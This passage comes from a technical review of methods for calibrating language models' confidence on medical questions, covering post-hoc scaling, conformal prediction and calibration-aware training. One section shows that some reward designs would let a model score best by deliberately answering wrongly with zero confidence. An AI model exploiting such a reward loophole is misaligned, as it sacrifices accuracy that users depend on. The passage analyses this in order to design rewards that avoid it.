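The method carries over the base model's errors, and it doesn't always work best. For Yi-1.5 34B, averaging the model's predictions over reordered answer options gave an ECE of 0.046, less than half of SupportCal's. Luo and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary temperature scaling fitted on labeled data, so it's unclear how much collecting labels would help. They also didn't test any medical models. A developer could use the method on a medical model only if its base version were available and well calibrated on the relevant questions.

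### Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

A single temperature can only stretch or shrink the scores. Platt scaling adds a second number. For a confidence with log-odds z, the corrected value is

σ(a·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and log loss on labelled questions sets a and b. If b is 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The extra term can undo a constant shift, such as the fixed bonus in the earlier example of preference tuning, where a = 1 and b = −2 recover the original confidences.

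Histogram binning sorts labelled answers into confidence bins and replaces each bin's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error. Isotonic regression also fits the bin boundaries, and it requires that corrected confidence never fall as raw confidence rises. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at confidence 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 60%, 75% and 70% of them are right, respectively. Accuracy falls between the last two groups, so the method merges them and gives both a confidence of 0.725. Merging creates ties, which can slightly change AUROC.

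Guo and colleagues compared these methods on several image and text classifiers. The table gives ECE on one image set and four text sets.

| Test set | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images, one network) | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| 20 News | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.055 |
| Reuters | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
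| Film reviews, five classes | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Temperature scaling did best on most of the image tests, while either binning or isotonic regression was narrowly best on three of the four text datasets. Binning and isotonic regression both made calibration worse on Reuters, where it was already good. The tests used small networks from 2017, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

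More flexible corrections can also make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full table of weights, raised the ECE of the same CIFAR-100 network from 0.165 to 0.255 because it had too many parameters for the amount of labelled data.

The number of labels is therefore a reasonable guide to the choice of method. With 200 labelled answers in ten equal bins, each corrected value depends on only 20 answers. If a bin's true accuracy is 0.70, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. Temperature or Platt scaling is safer at that size. Isotonic regression makes more sense when there are thousands of labels and neither temperature nor Platt scaling fits the calibration curve. Histogram binning suits written confidences because they mostly take a few round values.

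### Temperatures that vary by task or input

Some methods train a small network to predict the temperature. *Thermometer* (2024) trains one on labelled data from many tasks and keeps the language model fixed. Each training step uses a batch of questions from one randomly chosen task. The network takes the language model's internal features for each question as input and predicts a temperature. The average of these predictions becomes the temperature for the whole batch, and the loss on the batch then updates the network.

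Because the small network takes only the questions as input, it can estimate a temperature for a new task without any answers. A hospital could give it unlabelled questions from its own wards. The estimate would be less trustworthy if the training tasks contained no similar questions.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) introduces a method that varies the temperature from token to token, and reports that it is most useful for models that have had RLHF. Unlike an ordinary temperature, which is the same for all inputs, an adaptive one can lower confidence on one kind of question and raise it on another, so it could also improve or damage the ranking of answers.

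*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* found that a single fitted temperature beat more complex token-level methods in its free-text tests, so the extra flexibility doesn't always help. Before adopting a learned temperature, a developer should compare it with a single fitted one on the same clinical questions.

### Opposite errors in two specialties

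A correction fitted to a mixed set of questions can make a model look perfectly calibrated overall while leaving it miscalibrated in every specialty. Suppose the corrected model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer on a set of two-option questions, half in cardiology and half in psychiatry. If it is right 90% of the time in cardiology and 70% in psychiatry, its confidence matches its overall accuracy of 80% but is too low for cardiology and too high for psychiatry.

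| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.63 |
| Psychiatry | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 1.64 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

The pooled ECE is 0 and the fitted temperature is 1, so temperature scaling changes nothing. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling fail in the same way, because their only input is the confidence, which is 0.80 in both specialties.

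A pooled fit can also worsen calibration in a specialty where it was already good. If accuracy were 80% in cardiology and 60% in psychiatry, the fit would lower every confidence from 0.80 to 0.70. The gap in psychiatry would shrink from 0.20 to 0.10, but the model would go from perfectly calibrated in cardiology to underconfident by 0.10.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found this pattern in real models. They tested 12 base models on four datasets, including MedMCQA. Their method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors near each other, then averages the difference between correctness and confidence among neighbours. This reveals regions where a model is overconfident or underconfident, without anyone having to define the groups in advance.

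In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average. For Llama 3.2 1B on MedMCQA, the difference was 0.084. It fell to almost zero when Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels used to find the regions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often worsened it in regions that had been well calibrated. A local correction, based on each question's neighbours, improved the poorly calibrated regions without harming the well-calibrated ones. The regions don't correspond to medical specialties, so the study doesn't show which departments would be affected. Earlier figures for six commercial models show that ECE differs between specialties, but not whether the errors are in opposite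 directions.

A hospital with enough labelled cases can at least check the signed gap in each specialty after fitting. Separate temperatures would help where the gaps clearly differ, but each one needs labelled cases from its own specialty. With 50 cases in a specialty and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06, which is too large for the hospital to detect modest errors.

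### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead produces sets of answers guaranteed to contain the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Testoni and Calixto applied it to sampled answers, but it also works with option probabilities.

Each labelled question's score is then 1 minus the probability of its correct option. With n scores sorted from low to high, the threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. For 99 scores, that is the 90th. The set for a new question includes every option whose score is at or below the threshold. If the options have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their scores are 0.10, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, so a threshold of 0.92 keeps only the first option, while 0.95 keeps the first two.

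If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th. This guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but if the model is often confidently wrong, the threshold rises and the sets get larger.

The 90% is an average over similar cases, so the chance that a set contains the right answer can be higher or lower for a particular patient. For example, the sets might contain the right answer for 98% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones. The rate also depends on which labelled questions were used to set the threshold, and with 99 questions it typically varies by about 3 percentage points.

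A set also supports different decisions than a calibrated probability does. With a probability of 0.65, a clinician can weigh the loss from a missed error against the effort of checking. A set of two diagnoses narrows down what to rule out, but doesn't show how likely each one is.

### When the new questions are different

Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as the questions the model later answers. Real cases often lack information that exam questions include. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) changed 500 MedMCQA questions in two ways, and their results suggest when a correction would still work on questions unlike those used to fit it.

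The researchers first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete or ambiguous, but left the details unchanged. Accuracy moved by at most 2.4 points in any of the five models, although the abstract describes it as falling. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy moved by at most 3.4 points, so a correction fitted on the original questions would probably still have worked well on the questions with warnings. Since accuracy hadn't dropped, there was little reason for confidence to drop, though the researchers criticise the models for staying confident.

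Second, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that option as right. They didn't fit any correction, but their figures allow a rough test of one. The last column below shows the gap that remains after subtracting each model's gap on the complete questions from its confidence on the altered ones.

| Model | Complete: right (%) | Complete: confidence | Removed: right (%) | Removed: confidence | Gap left after correction |
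|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 0.81 | 19.2 | 0.69 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 0.91 | 38.2 | 0.86 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 0.90 | 36.8 | 0.87 | +0.31 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 49.8 | 0.99 | 23.8 | 1.00 | +0.27 |

The correction fails in all four models. GPT-5 was the best calibrated on complete questions but has the largest calibration gap after correction. A more flexible correction would probably fail too, because it would still depend only on confidence, and GPT-4o's average confidence fell by less than 5 points while its accuracy fell by 40. Token probabilities wouldn't have helped much in detecting the drop either, since GPT-4o's averaged 0.88 on the altered questions. The fifth model, Llama 3, is missing from the table because its published figures conflict, with more confident errors (82.8%) than total errors (79.8%).

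The test is somewhat unfair, and harsher than one in which information is missing in the ordinary way. The description of the patient stays complete, so a good doctor would often know the answer and see that it wasn't listed. "Insufficient information" then describes the problem poorly, and a model might reasonably pick the closest remaining option. A better test would remove a laboratory result or part of the history and ask doctors which cases could still be answered.

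Even so, a temperature fitted on complete exam questions shouldn't count as a correction for incomplete records. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its prediction set can't include the right diagnosis if that diagnosis isn't among the options. Adding incomplete cases to the fitting set would help, but a single pooled correction would then also lower confidence on complete cases, as in the example with two specialties. A separate check for missing information would avoid that.

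### Closed models

Users of closed models often can't see token probabilities, but they can recalibrate confidence scores they get in other ways. They can ask the model for its confidence in an answer as a percentage, preferably in a new prompt that presents the answer as the user's, or they can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a version of temperature scaling for a stated confidence s:

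corrected s = σ( (1/T) · log(s / (1 − s)) )

The user collects the model's stated confidences on labelled questions, then finds the temperature T that minimizes log loss when the log-odds of each confidence are divided by T. With a T of 3, a stated confidence of 95% becomes about 73%.

This formula has two limits. A stated confidence of 100% stays at 100% whatever T is, so the user has to cap it first, say at 99%. A confidence above 50% also cannot fall below 50%, which is a problem if a model's stated confidence is 90% but it is right 40% of the time. Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression don't have the second limit.

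They worked well on stated confidence in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images. The figures below are averages over open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method uses only the confidence a model states, so it would work the same way on a closed model.

| Question type | ECE, uncorrected | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
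|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open-ended | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

Prompting reduced calibration error much less. Asking the model for several candidate answers lowered ECE only to 0.356 on open-ended questions. Adaptive calibration error after correction was less impressive, at about 0.10 for both question types.

If a model states 95% for right and wrong answers alike, Platt scaling will replace 95% with the model's overall accuracy. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* notes that better calibration doesn't necessarily help systems that answer only when confident enough, because they depend on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this ranking, so it is worth checking before fitting anything. If it is near 0.5, collecting repeated answers is a better use of effort than a more elaborate correction.

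The correction is also specific to one version of the model and one prompt. A provider may update a closed model without changing its name, so a hospital should keep a set of labelled cases and rerun them regularly.

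## Training methods that protect or restore calibration

Recalibrating a finished model barely changes how its answers rank by confidence, so it can't help much when the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Further training can change that ranking, but it takes more data and compute than temperature scaling and can change the model's answers as well as its confidence.

### Penalties for confident errors

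Developers can add a penalty to supervised training that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong output. Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, using patient notes that medical students wrote for a US licensing examination. They trained Mistral Nemo to find the passages that matched a checklist for each case. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of expected items that the model finds.

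Training had two phases. The first was ordinary instruction tuning on annotated notes, and the second added two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + 0.2 · (penalty for invented items) + 0.5 · (penalty for missed items)

The penalty for invented items counts only errors above a confidence threshold, which rises from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. Missed items have a larger weight because, after the first phase, the model missed more items than it invented.

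With 100 training notes, F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986 during the second phase, while mean confidence stayed near 0.84. ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.147. Nearly all of the final calibration error is underconfidence, since mean confidence ended 0.146 below F1. The Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. Here, ECE and the Brier score compare confidence with a partial-credit score for each item, so they aren't comparable with the figures for multiple-choice questions.

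Abumelha and colleagues argue that underconfidence is the safer fault in medicine. Underconfidence reduces the risk of trusting a wrong item, but it also wastes reviewers' time. By the end of training, items with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 scored about 0.14 higher than their confidence, so a reviewer who checked every item below 0.9 would mostly reread correct ones.

The second phase did not visibly reduce accuracy. On 200 separate notes, F1 was 0.949 after the first phase and 0.973 after the second. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model for the same extra time without the penalties, so the penalties may not explain either the higher F1 or the steady confidence. The researchers also adjusted the confidence scores for length and added random noise to them, which could have kept confidence steady.

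Somers and Kim took a different approach, which was to skip updates that the model doesn't need. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU and changed its weights only when it did not sufficiently know the answer. A conditional rule could cut off the usual push on the correct option's score, 1 − p_c, at a threshold τ:

push = 1 − p_c if p_c < τ, and 0 otherwise

If τ were 0.8, training would do little to push the model's confidence far above 0.8, so the model would be underconfident even on questions it always gets right. The results fit this pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more overconfident than the base model, and conditional updating made it more underconfident. Conditional updating also spread the confidence scores more evenly, which gives a later correction more variation to use.

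Wang and colleagues had mixed results when they removed a quarter of the known questions before training. A conditional rule could do better because it can respond to what the model learns during training, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on medical questions.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence q after its answer, and they subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

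R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − [p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. It is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward matter. The table gives expected rewards for a question where option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. The model can also give an answer to which it assigns a 0% chance of being right.

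| Answer and stated confidence | Correctness only | Squared error only | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| A, 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −∞ |
| B, 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With squared error only, a model does best by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Adding the correctness reward removes that incentive. The logarithmic score (log q for a right answer, log(1 − q) for a wrong one) is less safe because it has no lower limit. If the best available answer were right only half the time, its expected reward in the last column would be −0.19, and the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. A larger weight on correctness would make this rarer but wouldn't rule it out for very hard questions.

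Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

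| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the plain correctness reward had an ECE equal to its error rate on both HotpotQA and the other question sets, and an AUROC of 0.50, so it seems to have reported almost complete confidence every time. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by 0.9 points. Its ECE was still 0.21 on the other sets, so calibration learned on general questions may not hold on a hospital's own questions.

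Most of the calibration gain came from RLCR's reward. When the researchers prompted the model trained with the correctness reward to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long as those of RLCR with the analysis.

In a separate run on mathematics, brief supervised training before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. However, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the supervised training and 47.8% for the base model. Neither experiment used a medical test set.

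Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on medical questions in *Rewarding Doubt*. They used the logarithmic score but avoided its incentive to answer wrongly by having the model generate its answer first and holding that answer fixed. They then trained only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on MedQA without any medical training.

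| Test and method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 63.1 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| TriviaQA, after training | 63.1 | 0.023 | 0.859 |
| MedQA, before training | 50.7 | 0.448 | 0.508 |
| MedQA, classifier on the model's internal state | 50.5 | 0.210 | 0.551 |
| MedQA, after training | 51.6 | 0.115 | 0.665 |

This result is encouraging for medicine because the model's confidence went from uninformative to somewhat informative with no loss of accuracy. The improvement varies by dataset, though. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29.

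An AUROC of 0.665 is also modest for MedQA. In Bentegeac and colleagues' comparison, the option probability of Phi-3-Mini, a smaller model, reached 0.71 without any such training, although the questions and prompts differed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained each model for a week on one graphics processor, so a developer who can see token probabilities should try those first.

Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to correct the option probability itself. They had found that reasoning pushes the final letter's probability close to 1 in nearly every sampled answer, so reinforcement learning has almost no moderately confident answers to reward. They took the letter out of the reinforcement learning objective and trained it with a cross-entropy loss instead. The target puts all the probability on the model's chosen letter if it is right and spreads the probability equally over the K options if it is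 wrong. The even spread lowers confidence without pushing the model to write a letter that contradicts its reasoning.

This target doesn't lead to perfect calibration, even in theory. On questions that the model can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when confidence in the chosen letter equals the average target:

c = p + (1 − p) / K

If a model's answer to a four-option question is right 70% of the time, its confidence would settle at 0.775, which is 7.5 percentage points too high. The remaining overconfidence is larger for questions with fewer options and for less accurate models.

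The method still improved calibration on CommonsenseQA at all three model sizes.

| Qwen3 size | Accuracy (%): correctness reward | With letter loss | ECE: correctness reward | With letter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 73.7 | 73.7 | 0.244 | 0.160 |
| 4B | 81.8 | 79.2 | 0.170 | 0.129 |
| 8B | 83.8 | 82.4 | 0.148 | 0.106 |

The larger models lost 1.4 to 2.7 points of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, which the models hadn't been trained on, accuracy rose slightly and ECE fell to between 0.018 and 0.053. Supervised fine-tuning still gave better calibration on CommonsenseQA.

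### The base model as a reference

Preference tuning tends to sharpen a model's probabilities, so the model from before that tuning can help correct them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DACA, the label-free method that SupportCal later modified. DACA fits the temperature only on questions where the tuned model and its base model give the same answer.

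To see why the other questions are dropped, and what problems this can cause, suppose a tuned model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its chosen answer on each of 100 two-option questions.

| | Questions | Base model's probability for the tuned model's choice | Tuned model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Models disagree | 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | 0.635 | 0.71 |

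Matching the tuned model's confidence to the base model's on every question would lower it to 0.635, which is 7.5 points too low. Matching it only on questions where the two models agree gives 0.80, which is right for those questions but 9 points too high overall. Excluding the questions where they disagree therefore avoids underconfidence but can leave some overconfidence, because the tuned model may be less accurate on those questions.

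Luo and colleagues report that DACA improves calibration by up to 15.08% on common benchmarks. The medical evidence comes from the later SupportCal study, where it removed most of the general models' calibration error on MedMCQA without changing their answers.

Xiao and colleagues instead train the model again after preference tuning, on questions from the field where developers will use it. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, can restore calibration without reducing performance while the model is in a calibratable regime. Further training for higher accuracy eventually moves the model into a non-calibratable regime, where they add an ECE penalty to the loss to keep calibration error low. Yaldiz and colleagues describe the method as a modified form of supervised fine-tuning that doesn't involve reasoning text.

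Xiao and colleagues evaluated tuned models on a mix of general questions and some from MedMCQA. This is weaker evidence for medicine than a separate medical result would be, and they didn't start from a clinical model.

Their distinction is a useful warning to developers who choose the most accurate version of a model, since that version may be harder to calibrate. Abumelha and colleagues place their model in the non-calibratable regime. That seems doubtful, because the model was underconfident by a fairly steady amount, and a simple correction after training could remove much of the error.

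Averaging a medical model's weights with its parent's is another way to use an earlier model, but it didn't improve BioMistral's average calibration.

### Stated confidence on medical images

In the most detailed medical experiment, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (*Just how sure are you?*, 2026) fine-tuned a medical model, MedGemma-4B, and a general one, Qwen2-VL-7B, to state their confidence in answers about images. They built on ConfTuner, an earlier method that applies a Brier-type loss to the probabilities a model assigns to the confidence numbers it might write.

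One training method uses four versions of each question, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The altered options keep the right answer but replace the wrong ones and shuffle the order. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its confidence.

The full loss is

L = λ · L_Brier + (1 − λ) · L_anchor + α · L_align + β · L_KL

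with four terms:

- L_Brier is the expected squared distance between stated confidence and â.
- L_anchor is the expected squared distance between stated confidence and 0.5, which discourages extreme values.
- L_align penalises the model if its confidence changes between versions by a different amount from its accuracy. If hiding the image lowers accuracy by 40 points, confidence should fall by 40 points too.
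- L_KL keeps the probabilities of the answer text close to those of the original model.

The researchers trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and tested on two other sets as well.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%): untrained | New method | ECE: untrained | ConfTuner | New method | AUROC: untrained | ConfTuner | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 70.5 | 80.5 | 0.146 | 0.074 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.708 | 0.926 |
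| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 45.5 | 46.3 | 0.445 | 0.299 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 23.8 | 23.4 | 0.656 | 0.561 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.507 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 58.7 | 66.0 | 0.381 | 0.068 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 48.8 | 49.0 | 0.504 | 0.229 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.672 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 19.8 | 19.4 | 0.790 | 0.360 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.487 |

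The new method has the best average ECE and AUROC for both models. Its ECE on OmniMedVQA is worse than ConfTuner's, though, and for MedGemma it is even worse than before training. The anchor term may be the reason. On their own, the Brier and anchor terms favour a confidence of

c = λâ + (1 − λ) · 0.5

The MedGemma run used a λ of 0.2, which gives a confidence of only 0.6 for an answer that is always right. The alignment term can widen that range, but a strong pull towards 0.5 would still tend to make the model underconfident on a test where its accuracy is 80%. An AUROC of 0.926 means the ranking is very good, so recalibration after training could probably correct the confidence scale.

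The alignment and KL terms also seem to matter. Without the alignment term, AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell by about a fifth for MedGemma, but only from 0.884 to 0.835 for Qwen2-VL. Without the KL term, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 15 points on PMC-VQA and 11.3 points on MedXpertQA, so training confidence can damage a model's answers if nothing protects them.

The comparison with ConfTuner isn't entirely even. Both methods used the same 4,000 questions, but ConfTuner was trained only on the original version of each. The new method also needed 160,000 sampled answers to set its targets. Training ConfTuner on all four variants of each question would show how much of the new method's advantage comes from the extra data.

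None of the methods Senoglu and colleagues tried, including two that sample repeatedly, could separate right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 for every method. The models were right 18% to 24% of the time, no better than guessing among the four options in the prompt. If a model's right answers are mostly lucky guesses, its confidence can't distinguish them from its wrong answers.

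ECE can still improve in this situation. MedGemma's fell from 0.656 to 0.184 because the model learned to state much lower confidence. A clinician could use that lower confidence to decide not to rely on the model for such questions, but not to decide which answers to keep.

### Hallucination-aware calibration

Another way to improve the ranking is to add a second signal, without any further training of the model. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (April 2026) introduces hallucination-aware calibration, which extends Platt scaling:

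s = σ(a·c + b·h + d)

Here c is the model's confidence and h is a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, meaning one that the image doesn't support. To compute h, the researchers draw ten answers from the original image and ten from a slightly altered copy, then measure the entropy of a distribution that contrasts the two sets. They fit a, b and d on labelled answers.

The extra term can separate answers with the same stated confidence by lowering the scores of those that seem poorly grounded in the image. Across eight general models, it raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions. Calibration error was about as low as with ordinary Platt scaling.

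Results on closed-ended questions were inconsistent. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.558 to 0.547. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked better as a signal on those questions and raised AUROC by a further 0.15 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The method gets close to its best results with only 100 to 200 labelled answers, but it requires 20 extra generations for every new question. The study didn't include medically fine-tuned models.

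### Data, access and clinical evidence

All of these methods except DACA and hallucination-aware calibration require access to the model's weights, so users of closed models can't use them unless the provider offers suitable training.

| Method | Data | Access | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for confident errors (Abumelha and colleagues) | 100 to 700 annotated notes | Weights | Student examination notes; F1 and ECE both rose |
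| Conditional updates (Somers and Kim) | Questions with answers | Weights | Only MMLU, a general examination with some medical subjects |
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | 15,000 to 20,000 questions with checkable answers | Weights | None |
| Logarithmic reward (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | General trivia with answers | Weights | MedQA; ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 |
| Letter loss (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 500 labelled examples per task | Weights | None |
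| DACA (Luo and colleagues) | Unlabelled questions | Option probabilities from both models | MedMCQA, in the SupportCal study |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning (Xiao and colleagues) | Labelled questions from the target field | Weights | MedMCQA, mixed with general questions |
| Trained stated confidence (Senoglu and colleagues) | 4,000 labelled image questions and 160,000 sampled answers | Weights | Three medical image sets |
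| Hallucination-aware calibration (*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*) | 100 to 200 labelled answers | Repeated answers and stated confidence | Three medical image sets |

All the clinical evidence comes from examinations and benchmark questions, and none of it from patient care.

If a developer only wants a lower ECE, training is hard to justify before trying a simple correction such as Platt scaling. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Platt scaling brought the average ECE of stated confidence to about 0.04, lower than Senoglu and colleagues achieved on any of their three tests. However, the two studies used different models and questions. Platt scaling was also fitted on labelled answers from the same datasets it was tested on, whereas two of Senoglu and colleagues' tests were new to the model.

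Training is more useful when a model's confidence scores do a poor job of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On OmniMedVQA, it raised AUROC by about 0.3 for both models, which Platt scaling cannot do. The two approaches can also be combined, and Yaldiz and colleagues usually got the best calibration by correcting their models after training. Senoglu and colleagues didn't try Platt scaling on either the trained or the untrained models, so it isn't clear how much of their improvement in ECE required training.
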